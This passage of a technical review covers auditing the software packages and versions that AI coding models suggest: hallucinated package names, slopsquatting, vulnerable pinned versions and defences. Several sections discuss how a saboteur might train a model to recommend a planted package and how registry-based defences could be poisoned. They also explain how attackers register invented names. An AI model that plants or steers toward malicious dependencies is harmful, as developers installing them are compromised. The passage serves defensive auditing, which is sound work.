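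The next step removes standard-library modules, which come with the language and need no installation. In the example this removes `os`. Djire and colleagues found that skipping this step raised the measured share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3% with default sampling, and by 9.4 percentage points in their worst case. They present this as a systematic flaw in earlier evaluations. Churilov, however, followed Spracklen and colleagues' approach to extraction and found no standard-library names among his candidates. The difference may be due to the request, since Djire and colleagues asked for a bare list of packages, and small models seem to pad such lists with modules like `os` and `json`.

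The standard library also changes over time. For example, Python dropped the module distutils in version 3.12. Churilov combines the standard library lists for Python 3.10 to 3.13 to avoid false alarms from such changes.

The last step is to match import names to packages. `PIL` comes from Pillow and `sklearn` from scikit-learn, and no spelling rule would predict either match. Churilov uses a table of about 1,157 names from pipreqs, a tool that works out a project's requirements from its imports, as do Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues still could not find the package in 241 cases because its import name differed from its package name, and they attribute some of these to gaps in the table.

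This translation should apply only to imports. An extractor that also translated install commands would hide mistakes such as `pip install camelot` for the PDF library. Churilov's rule keeps a name under suspicion if it appears even once as the target of an install command. As worded, the rule could let one bad install command keep correct imports of the same name in the count. Judging each mention by whether it came from an import or an install command would avoid this.

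After these steps, the example contains two packages, Pillow and scikit-learn. Each appears in both the install command and an import, so the auditor has to decide whether to count two mentions or four, and apply the same rule throughout.

### Judging whether a package existed

The last step is to check whether the package existed when the model named it. If the list of packages used for the check is older than the answers, new packages will look invented. If the check happens much later than the answers, an invented name may look real because somebody has registered it in the meantime.

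Churilov's final version deals with both. He generated the answers in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. He queried each registry through two separate services, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the checks agreed. Where a package existed, he compared its creation date with the time of the answer. If the package was older, the name was a false alarm. If it was newer, the model had invented the name before somebody registered it. If the evidence conflicted, he marked the name as unknown.

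The method depends on having a time for each answer and on the registry's dates, which can be wrong or missing. PyPI's creation date is the date of the earliest file still visible, so it can be too late if the owner has deleted older files. Packages that PyPI removed for containing malware have no creation date, though an auditor would particularly want to know about them.

### What Churilov's correction removed

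Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared names with lists from 2025 and treated the import names of real packages as package names. They counted 1,394 mentions of invented packages for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the November 2026 version counts 1,098. The table shows why he removed the other 296.

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| The name was the import name of a real package | 189 |
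| The package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| The registry would not accept such a name | 44 |
| The checks could not settle whether the package existed | 11 |
| The name was a spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

Nearly two thirds of the removed mentions were correct import statements. Removing these was the largest correction for all five models, but the other corrections varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 169 mentions because the registry would reject the name, almost four times as many as Haiku. An auditor therefore can't correct an old rate by subtracting a fifth, even though each of these models lost roughly that much.

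The study's main comparisons held after the corrections. Haiku still had the lowest share of invented names among package mentions, and every model still did worse in Python than in JavaScript. The errors had a larger effect on lists of individual names. Of the 121 Python names that the stored data listed as invented by all five models, 26 came only from correct imports.

Some overcounting probably remains. The pipreqs table misses rarer import names, and Churilov applied the import rule only to Python. His JavaScript results still include four names under the `@ember` scope, mentioned 148 times in total. These are modules inside the main package of Ember, a web framework, so importing them can be correct.

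The superseded figures are still in circulation. The abstract of an October 2026 talk at an Open Source Security Foundation event (OpenSSF, 2026) gives the old range of 4.62% to 6.10%, as the talk came before the correction. Anyone who cites Churilov should check which version a number comes from. The old rates can't be reproduced exactly; when Churilov applied the earlier method to his stored data, he got 4.61% to 6.08%.

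### Mention rate and generation rate

Once the names are clean, there are two common ways to measure how many are hallucinated. The mention rate is the share of package mentions that are hallucinated, and the generation rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated name.

Suppose a model gives ten answers that mention 20 packages in total, and four of those packages are invented, all in the same answer. The mention rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the generation rate is 1 out of 10, or 10%. If the model then refuses ten more requests, the mention rate stays at 20% because refusals contain no package names, but the generation rate falls to 5%.

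Switching from mention rate to generation rate can reverse a ranking. Of the five models Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention rate (5.02%) but the lowest generation rate (2.15%). Haiku has the lowest mention rate (3.63%) and a generation rate of 2.34%. GPT-5.4-mini does better on generation rate mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Excluding refusals, its generation rate is about 3.1% and Haiku's is about 2.4%, so Haiku again has the lower rate.

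The generation rate is closer to what a developer experiences, since it is the chance that a request leads to at least one invented name. The mention rate should be used for comparison with the results of Spracklen and colleagues. An audit should report both rates and the number of refusals.

Other studies use different measures that look similar. Djire and colleagues report the mention rate under the name "micro" and add a "macro" rate, which is the invented share of each answer's packages, averaged over all prompts. For the smallest Qwen model on Rust, the micro rate is 63.1% and the macro rate is 39.8%. Long lists of packages contained more invented names, and they count for more in the micro rate. Answers with no packages count as zero in the macro rate, so a model can lower that rate by naming no packages.

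Khanmohammadi and colleagues count each distinct name once, which gives 14.4% for Python in the ChatGPT conversations. A name that appeared once therefore counts as much as numpy, so the figure isn't comparable with Churilov's. For newer models, they report 47 distinct invented Python names but also report that 132 of them appeared only once, so these results can't be right as printed.

None of these rates is much use for detecting steering. If a model put an attacker's package into every answer to 50 web-scraping requests in a set of 40,000 prompts, about 0.1% of the answers would be affected. If the package was real, it would not count as a hallucination. To find it, the auditor must count each package separately for each kind of task, which is possible only if the extraction kept the real names as well as the invented ones.

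## Checking for packages that do not exist

With a clean list of package names, an auditor can look each one up in the registry and flag those that are missing. These may be ordinary mistakes, which attackers can still exploit, or a saboteur may have trained the model to suggest them. To tell which missing names deserve attention, the auditor needs to know how often ordinary models invent names and what those names usually look like.

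### Why models invent names

A language model writes a package name the same way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. It doesn't look the name up in a registry unless it has a search tool. If the training data mentions a package often, the likely tokens spell its real name. Otherwise the model may produce a name that follows the usual naming conventions but doesn't belong to any package.

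Churilov gives an example that is safe to print. In code for monitoring an application, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which exists, and `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't. Nothing about the two names shows which one is real. (Outsiders can't register the missing one, because the `@opentelemetry` scope already has an owner.)

He suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The companies train their models on much the same web pages, including tutorials and forum posts that often call a package by its module name or a nickname. Models also extend naming conventions too far, for example by treating Ember's internal modules as separate packages.

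Spracklen and colleagues tested other explanations on 76,489 distinct Python package names that their models had invented. Confusion between languages accounts for some of them, since 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Most weren't misspellings either, since only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real name and 48.6% were at least six changes away.

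They also found that rates were about 10% higher for recent topics and packages, and attributed this partly to the date when a model's training data ends. Churilov's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The "recent" prompts date from 2023, well before the release of the five models he tested, yet all five did worse on them than on the older prompts. Perhaps people have written less about the newer packages.

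Models can often recognise an invented package name afterwards. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called nearly every name valid. So a model may invent a name that it could have identified as false, and nobody has yet explained exactly why.

### How an attacker profits

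In slopsquatting, an attacker collects package names that models have invented, publishes malware under some of them and waits for developers to install it. The most useful names are those that models are most likely to give developers, and the best guide to these would be a registry's log of failed requests, which shows what people have tried to install. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the term to an April 2025 conversation about such logs.

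An organisation that downloads packages through its own proxy server can use the same kind of log defensively. Repeated failed requests for one package may mean that a coding tool keeps suggesting a name that an attacker could register.

There is some evidence that people install such packages. Spracklen and colleagues cite an experiment by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name, huggingface-cli. People downloaded it, and it became a dependency of other software. The dependencies are stronger evidence than the downloads, because automated systems also download new packages. Spracklen and colleagues decided against a similar test, partly because it would have misled users.

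### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. They extracted package names in three ways: searching each sample for install commands, giving the code back to the model and asking which packages the code needed, and asking the model which packages the original task would require. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

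The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, including 205,474 distinct names. The 19.7% figure is still widely quoted, but 13 of the 16 models were open, and most of those were small by current standards. The open models averaged 21.7%, and the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%.

An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model suggests it repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name appeared more than once for 58% of the prompts, including 43% where it appeared all ten times, and never reappeared for 39%.

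A strange package name that never reappears in ten further runs is not necessarily an extraction error, because ordinary invented names often fail to recur. Attackers would gain most from registering the names that do recur, so an audit should list those first among the risks.

### Rates in newer models

Churilov gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The table gives his corrected results from November 2026.

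| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

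The differences in mention rate among the last three models are not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for this.

Churilov concludes that these models are level with the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because the two studies extracted names differently. Churilov read install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got many of their names by asking the model for a list of packages. A model asked for a list may well include packages that its code would never use. This difference in method may also help explain why Python now has the higher rate for every model, whereas JavaScript had the higher average rate in 2024 (21.3% against 15.8%).

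Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, but he tested only one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models of the 2024 study. Small open models still often invent package names. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them across four languages and found an average rate of 29.7%, with individual rates from 16.1% for Mistral-7B to 47.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. In each of the three families that they tested in two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. An organisation that runs a small model on its own machines therefore shouldn't rely on Churilov's figures.

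None of these studies gives a rate for agents that can search a registry. The nearest evidence is the retrieval test by Djire and colleagues, in which adding registry information to the prompt reduced the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell most in Ruby and Rust, by 23.4 and 24.9 points, but rose in JavaScript. But retrieval only gives the model some real names to consider before it answers, whereas an agent can look up the exact name it is about to install.

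### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov instead looked for names that all five of his models had invented and found 104 (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm).

These 104 are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in his data, but they account for about 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all four companies' models. A defender could also catch a large share of the mentions with a short blocklist of these names.

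Just over half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a registered package. That may be partly coincidence, since PyPI and npm together hold about five million names and many short strings are close to one of them. Outsiders can't register some of the 104 shared names, because PyPI prohibits some names and four of the npm names are in the Ember organisation's scope. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register the other 12 npm names. There is no such count for the corrected PyPI list.

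A package name that many models invent is more dangerous than one that a single model invents, because more people may try to install it. But it is weaker evidence of sabotage, since a saboteur would have had to tamper with several companies' models or with training data that they share.

### What happens to invented names

Churilov sent his list of shared names to PyPI and Socket in April 2026, so they could act before he published anything. The next day he accidentally put the list in a public repository, where it stayed until November. He then used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

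Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. The rates were nearly the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). In the main comparison, which matched names by length and frequency, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered.

This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have gone largely unnoticed, since the archived copy had 20 downloads. The result doesn't justify printing invented names in an audit report.

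Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 new packages. Of the other three, one was empty, one was a placeholder whose publisher said it reserved the name, and one had contained malware that npm later removed. So at least one invented name became a malicious package, but the study doesn't show how many of the 22 are attacks. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them.

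He also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that don't count as invented but had hosted malware before he ran his tests. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with harmless placeholders. The other ten had been on PyPI, which no longer has the packages.

None of the 23 affects the headline rates. The npm placeholders existed when the models named them, and Churilov classed removed PyPI malware as "unknown" because it has no creation date. An audit that reports only the rate of invented names would therefore leave out some of the most worrying suggestions.

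Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems too strong for the 13 on npm, because the registry already holds those names. Socket judged one such placeholder in the original list to be unexploitable. The concern is more plausible for PyPI, if the registry allows new uploads under the old names. On either registry, the auditor can look up each name in OSV, a public database whose records of malicious packages remain after a registry removes the packages.

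### Why existence proves little

Finding a package name in a registry shows only that somebody, possibly an attacker, has published a package under that name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore reject a simple registry check as a defence.

The name may also belong to an unrelated project, as with the PDF library Camelot. Another library for reading tables from PDFs, tabula-py, has the same problem. Programs import it as `tabula`, but the PyPI package named tabula is an unrelated project. In these cases the lookup succeeds, but the developer gets the wrong software.

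The package's age is more informative. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) counts a Python package as valid only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. An audit can use the same rule. If a model without search tools suggests a package that first appeared after that date, the model cannot have learned about it from its training data. The model may have invented the name and somebody may have registered it since, so the package deserves a close inspection.

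The age check has gaps. PyPI's creation dates are sometimes too late, which can make a legitimate package look suspicious, and an attacker may have taken over an old package. Agents with search tools can learn about new packages legitimately, so the auditor needs a record of what those agents read.

It also helps to check whether the package provides the functions that the model's code calls, such as `camelot.read_pdf`. An auditor can do this by unpacking the files, without installing anything. This check is good at catching unrelated packages, but an attacker can copy a real library and add malware to it, so a package that passes may still be malicious.

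### What a planted name would look like

When models invent package names by mistake, the names often come from only one model, recur, and resemble nothing familiar. These would also be the obvious warning signs that a saboteur had trained a model to suggest a package that does not yet exist, so they do not reliably distinguish sabotage from ordinary error.

The 2024 figures put a rough limit on how much each sign can raise the odds that somebody planted a name. Among ordinary names, 81% came from only one model, so even if every planted name did too, this sign would multiply the odds by only about 1.2 (1/0.81). Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 1.2 to 1,000.

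Repetition is slightly more useful. If planted names always appeared in ten out of ten runs, seeing a name in all ten would multiply the odds that it was planted by at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3. The two factors can't simply be multiplied, because the study doesn't report whether recurring names are also more likely to be shared between models.

The limit of 1.2 is probably too low for names that a model suggests very often. In Churilov's data, the names common to all five models averaged 26 mentions, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Part of this difference is automatic, since a name needs at least five mentions to be shared by all five. Still, frequent names seem more likely to be shared, so a name that one model suggests dozens of times and no other model suggests would be unusual.

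A model from the same company as the audited one is not a reliable control. Of all the distinct package names that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented, only 17.6% came from both. The overlap was 34.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies.

A saboteur also has a good reason not to leave a planted name unregistered. Until the package exists, every installation fails and anyone else can register the name. Registering it before the model's release, or steering the model towards an existing package, would be safer, and a search for missing names would then find nothing. The main advantage of waiting is that the name looks like an ordinary mistake until the saboteur needs it.

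Auditors should keep the list of missing packages and check later whether anyone has registered the names. Only about 1% of the names in Churilov's study gained an owner within six months, so if somebody registers one of a few names that an auditor had already marked as odd, that is a stronger reason to investigate than the odd name alone. The new owner could still be a slopsquatter who found the name independently, or a researcher trying to protect users.

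### Reducing invention by changing the model

Spracklen and colleagues tried three defences on two open models. For retrieval, they added five statements about real packages to each prompt. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether its packages were valid and, if it answered no, had it try again up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on its earlier answers, with the invented names removed. The table shows the share of package mentions that referred to invented packages.

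| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best, but it made the models worse at programming in general. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-refinement did little for CodeLlama, as expected, since the model classifies nearly every package name as valid.

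Model editing tries to avoid this damage by changing only a small part of the model. BOUND, a method from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, starts with 50 prompts that often lead the model to invent names. It finds the five weight matrices that most affect how likely the model is to produce invented names rather than real ones, and adds a small trainable component to each. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's other behaviour.

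The researchers tested BOUND on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On new prompts asking for package recommendations, the average share of invented names fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. The starting rate is high because they used only prompts that had caused trouble before. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The benefit was much smaller when the models wrote programs instead of recommending packages. The share fell only from 26.2% to 22.8% in programs, and from 33.4% to 22.0% in install commands. For an organisation that wants to protect ordinary coding, the result for programs is more relevant than the 65.4% relative reduction for recommendations in the abstract.

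A low rate of invented packages can mislead. After full fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 suggested no invented packages in the study's install-command test, but it suggested no real ones either. A report on any defence should therefore include how many answers still name a real package. That count wouldn't show whether the packages are suitable, since Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not require a package to suit the task for it to count as valid.

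Methods that use the registry to decide which names are real have another weakness, which Churilov calls "oracle poisoning". If an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the method treats it as valid and may teach the model to keep suggesting it. BOUND's date rule makes this harder, because the attacker would have to publish the package before the model's original training data ended.

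### Restricting names during generation

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model from finishing an invented package name. When the model writes `pip install` in a block of code, the program starts filtering the model's next tokens. It sets a token's probability to zero unless the name, with that token added, could still become a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. The model can end the name only when it exactly matches an entry on the list.

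This reduced the share of invented names to zero on all five open models tested. Without the filter, DeepSeek Coder had invented 155 of the 1,847 packages it named. The design guarantees the drop to zero, so the filter's effects on speed and coding performance are more informative. Answers took 7% to 28% longer. The paper's text gives the extra time as 0.3 seconds or less, but its results list 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. HumanEval scores did not change, but this is weak evidence that the filter is harmless, because it acts only on install commands and HumanEval problems ask for short functions.

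The guarantee covers only names that follow `pip install`. The tests did not include requirements.txt files, build configurations or coding agents, and the filter does not check import statements. This leaves a lot uncovered, since install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output in the 2024 study, whose prompts did not ask for them.

The filter may also make some mistakes worse. If the model starts to write an invented name, the filter blocks the wrong ending but still lets the model complete a real name that begins with the same letters. An installation that would have failed can then succeed with a package unrelated to the task. The study did not measure how often this happens. The filter may also affect more than the invented names, because CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with it and 1,004 without it.

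The design's protection against sabotage depends on the list of allowed packages. If the list includes every package on PyPI, a package that an attacker has registered there is allowed too. The design also permits the organisation to supply a list of only the packages it has approved. That would block an unapproved package even if somebody had trained the model to prefer it, but only in install commands. The design requires control over how the model generates text, so a customer who uses a commercial model through an ordinary API would have to check the names against the approved list after receiving the answer.

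## Checking suggested versions for known vulnerabilities

A package can be real, popular and right for the task even though the version a model suggests has known security flaws. Software composition analysis (SCA) tools are designed to detect such versions. Their results are weaker evidence in a search for sabotage than in ordinary maintenance, because the tools often disagree about the same version and models that nobody has tampered with also routinely suggest vulnerable versions.

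### How SCA checks a version

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a correct program using cryptography, a Python encryption library, and adds a comment naming version 41.0.3. That version installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities (CVEs).

An SCA tool would probably miss this suggestion, because it reads manifests and lockfiles and the version appears only in a comment. The auditor first has to turn the comment into a manifest entry:

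```
cryptography==41.0.3
```

The next step is to resolve the transitive dependencies, preferably into a lockfile. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) studied 2,414 open-source projects with tools that produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. It argues that earlier studies found such tools inconsistent largely because the researchers ran them on manifests instead of lockfiles. With lockfiles, the lists were accurate and consistent. The auditor should also record the date of this step, because the package manager chooses transitive versions from those available that day.

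The tool then normalises each package name and looks it up in one or more advisory databases. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US government, adds a severity rating and the names of the affected products to each CVE record. The GitHub Advisory Database and OSV instead list the affected packages under their registry names, which makes matching easier.

An advisory usually gives a range of affected versions. For example, a range from 40.0.0 up to but not including 42.0.0 includes 41.0.3. The tool has to compare versions by the registry's rules, since sorting them as text would put 41.0.10 before 41.0.3. For their PinTrace benchmark, Wang and colleagues expanded every OSV range into a list of actual PyPI releases. They also merged records that describe the same flaw under different identifiers. Otherwise, some of the seven flaws in cryptography 41.0.3 could be counted more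 than once.

The tool ranks vulnerabilities by severity, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or above is Critical. Some tools also check whether the program can reach the flawed code. For example, if the flaw is in the part of a library that reads certificates, a script that only encrypts files may never call it.

Checking whether a program can reach the flawed code can rule out many scanner alerts. When Zhou and colleagues checked alerts by hand in a case study, 92.0% were false positives, mainly because the program couldn't reach that code. Analysing which functions call which removed 61.9% of the false positives. Out of 100 alerts, that would leave about 35 false ones and 8 real ones, assuming the analysis removed no real ones. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a study of Java packages in which under 1% had a call path to vulnerable code.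 This kind of analysis is hard to automate because the main advisory databases often don't name the flawed function in a form that a program can use.

Whether an unreachable flaw counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor assessing how much danger the program is in can put such flaws at the bottom of the list, but one testing whether the model tends to suggest vulnerable versions still has to count them, because the model chose the version. In a search for sabotage, a flaw that the model's own code exposes to outside input deserves a closer look than one in a function that nothing calls, because the model wrote both the version number and the code that calls the library.

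### Why scanners disagree

SCA tools can give very different results for the same software. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a test of two popular scanners on the same 1,151 SBOMs, in which Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype reported 43,553.

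A more recent comparison, *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026), tested five tools and services on 28 March 2026. It gave them all the same exact package versions, so they didn't have to find the dependencies themselves. The reference set, taken from OSV, had 1,000 entries, each pairing a package version with one of its known flaws. The table shows the results for the 250 PyPI entries.

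| Tool or service | OSV entries it found | Its findings that were in the OSV set |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 95% | 67% |
| Trivy | 94% | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 86% | 40% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 78% | 53% |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 69% | 66% |

The study measures agreement with OSV, and a finding that is missing from OSV may still be correct, so the last column doesn't measure false alarms. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. Mandl and colleagues describe the PyPI entries in the sample as covering 76 components, but their averages only make sense if these are 76 versions of about 33 packages.

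Most of the disagreement between tools has been traced to the data behind them. Some databases lack advisories that others have. NVD's product names don't always correspond to one package, and *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) notes that matching these names to packages causes both false alarms and missed flaws. Tools also interpret version ranges differently. For example, they may disagree on whether a range includes a pre-release such as 1.4.0-alpha.1.

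A tool that does well in one language may do badly in another, so an auditor needs to know how it performs on the language of the packages being checked. Dependency-Track found every reference entry for npm and for Maven, the Java registry, but it had the worst result for PyPI.

Using two sources greatly reduces the number of missed entries, though it produces more findings to check. Across all four registries in the study, Trivy missed 39 of the 1,000 entries and the GitHub database missed 52, but the study's pairwise counts imply that only four entries were missed by both. For comparing models, running the same tools on every model's answers on the same day matters more than using two sources. When Mandl and colleagues repeated their test a short time later, small changes in the advisory data shifted several tools' results.

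These tools miss some vulnerable code because it doesn't appear under its usual name. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) reports that tools handle copied or renamed components inconsistently. Tools can also miss software that somebody installs by hand. *Software Dark Matter* cites a study of more than 3,500 Docker images (packaged software environments) in which prominent tools missed 30% to 70% of such installations. Coding agents can install software this way too, so the auditor should compare the scanner's list with the commands the agent ran.

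### How often models suggest vulnerable versions

PinTrace measures how often ordinary models suggest vulnerable versions. Wang and colleagues gave its 1,000 tasks to ten models and checked the suggested versions against OSV data from February 2026. When asked to put a version next to each import, the models gave at least one library version with a known CVE in 36.70% (Qwen3-30B) to 55.70% (Kimi K2.5) of tasks.

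They describe these as tasks in which the model specified a version, but their formula divides by all 1,000 tasks and also counts the latest releases they filled in where a model gave no version. This matters most for Qwen3-30B, which specified versions for only 26.83% of its library references. The five models that specified versions for at least 88% are less affected, and their rates range from 46.2% to 52.1%.

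When asked for a manifest, GPT-5.4 specified versions for only about 176 library references, yet 281 tasks had a vulnerable version. At least 105 of those tasks must have got theirs from the latest release, which was assumed when the model gave no version. So a model that always recommended the newest version would also have suggested some vulnerable ones.

The study may also count too many flaws, because it covers only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which raises the rates, and doesn't test whether the generated code can reach the flaws. It may count too few because it checks only the libraries named in the answer and ignores transitive dependencies, which may have flaws of their own.

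Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions had a High or Critical rating, compared with 28.90% of all PyPI records in OSV. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models favour versions with especially serious flaws. That may be true, but this compares versions with individual records. If a version with several flaws gets the rating of its worst one, it will tend to rate higher than a single record. Either way, severe flaws are common in these versions, so finding one is weak evidence of sabotage.

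### Old versions that many models share

Models mostly suggest old versions. For each of the ten models, the median release date of the suggested versions was 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Wang and colleagues think this is because older releases have had more time to appear in tutorials, documentation and other people's manifests.

The exact lags are uncertain because, for six of the ten models, Wang and colleagues got the cutoff by asking the model, which is unreliable. These six include the models with the shortest lag (Kimi K2.5, 9 months) and the longest (Qwen3.5-397B, 31 months). Kimi also suggested 95 versions released after its supposed cutoff of April 2024, more than any other model. Wang and colleagues explain these as guesses about future version numbers, but a later cutoff would explain them too. The versions' release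 dates don't depend on the cutoff. The median suggested version was from July 2023 for Kimi and June 2023 for Qwen3.5, although both models came out in early 2026.

Depending on the model, 72.27% to 91.37% of the distinct CVEs in the versions it suggested had been disclosed before its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues conclude that the exposure was avoidable in principle. However, a model trained on a description of a flaw may well not connect it to a particular version number when writing an import.

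Different models also choose the same versions. Of the versions that models gave for the requests library, 75% were 2.31.0, and for djangorestframework, a library for building web services, 73% were 3.14.0. The most common numpy version, 1.24.3, made up 43%. Requests 2.31.0 and djangorestframework 3.14.0 have known CVEs, and each appeared in the answers of at least nine of the ten models.

Some of the convergence the study reports comes from the versions it filled in, probably including Django 6.0.1 and perhaps Flask 3.1.2. This doesn't explain the convergence on requests 2.31.0, an old release that models specified themselves.

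Replacing a vulnerable version often takes more than a small update. Wang and colleagues found 1,289 distinct combinations of a library and a vulnerable version. For 95.11% of them, every release with the same major version number (the first number) had at least one CVE. But they also found a release without known CVEs for 91.33% of the libraries in the benchmark, so the clean releases must nearly always have a different major version number. Each library is therefore worth checking individually. Changing the major version may also break the program.

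### Versions that do not install or do not exist

Many of the suggested versions would never have caused harm, because they don't work. Wang and colleagues tried to install each answer's packages under Python 3.12, then ran a type checker, which looks for errors such as calls to functions that the installed version lacks. When answers gave a version next to each import, only 19.70% to 63.20% of them passed. Failed installation was the most common problem for every model, affecting between 124 and 472 of the 1,000 tasks. Some versions had conflicting requirements, and others needed distutils, which Python 3.12 removed.

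They confirmed the problem on 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests. Nine of the ten models passed the tests less than 20% of the time, mostly because the packages would not install. GPT-5.4 passed 48.62% of the time. The Python version had a large effect. For DeepSeek V3.2, 90.77% of answers passed the installation and type checks under Python 3.10, but only 34.19% did under 3.12.

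To find out whether the code or the version was at fault, the researchers kept the code and replaced the version with one of up to six neighbouring releases. They used only tasks where the original versions had no known CVEs. Replacing the version fixed the installation in 17.19% to 55.00% of cases, depending on the model. The search covered only a few nearby releases, so the share that a different version would fix could be higher.

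These results give a better estimate of how many vulnerable suggestions could do damage. Between 7.60% and 26.30% of tasks had a known CVE and also passed the installation and type checks. This background rate is still high, but for most models it is about half the headline rate or less. A saboteur needs the version to install, so this group is more relevant to search. The auditor should repeat the installation with the Python version the organisation uses, since a version that fails under 3.12 may install on an older system.

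Some suggested versions have never existed. In PinTrace, 11.23% of library references with an inline version specified one that matched no release on PyPI. A typical mistake was opencv-python 4.8.0; the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.

The rate can be higher when the task is to recommend an upgrade. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* describes a test in which GPT-5 recommended upgrades for 36,870 components from business applications. By the company's count, 27.76% of the recommended versions did not exist. Sonatype sells a service that supplies upgrade advice to AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The model named nonexistent versions less often when it expressed high confidence, in 1.69% of those answers compared with 47.38% of its low-confidence ones. But it expressed high confidence in fewer than 4% of its answers.

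Newer models invent fewer versions. Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models, and the best invented about 6% of versions. The newer models also recommended staying on the current version about a third of the time, roughly twice as often as older models. Sonatype presents this as a hidden risk, although 93% to 95% of these recommendations were for components with no known vulnerabilities.

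An outsider can't exploit an invented version as easily as an invented package name, because only somebody who controls the package can publish a new version. But attackers sometimes take over real packages. According to Sonatype, GPT-5 recommended color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, versions of two JavaScript packages that attackers had hijacked after the model's training data ended. If those versions first appeared in the attack, the model must have invented their numbers. A missing version therefore belongs on the same watch list as a missing package name, with a lower priority.

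### Recording when a flaw became public

Saved answers will look worse over time, because researchers keep finding flaws in old releases. An audit that checks answers from January against an advisory database from October will count flaws that nobody had reported when the model gave those answers. If the auditor compares an old model's saved answers with new answers from another model, part of the difference may come from the age of the answers.

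For each vulnerable version, the auditor should record the dates of its release, the fix, the advisory, the model's answer and the audit. The auditor can then report two rates. The first counts only flaws that were public when the model answered, which makes it the fairer measure of the model's choice. To show what the organisation needs to fix now, the second includes every flaw known on the day of the audit.

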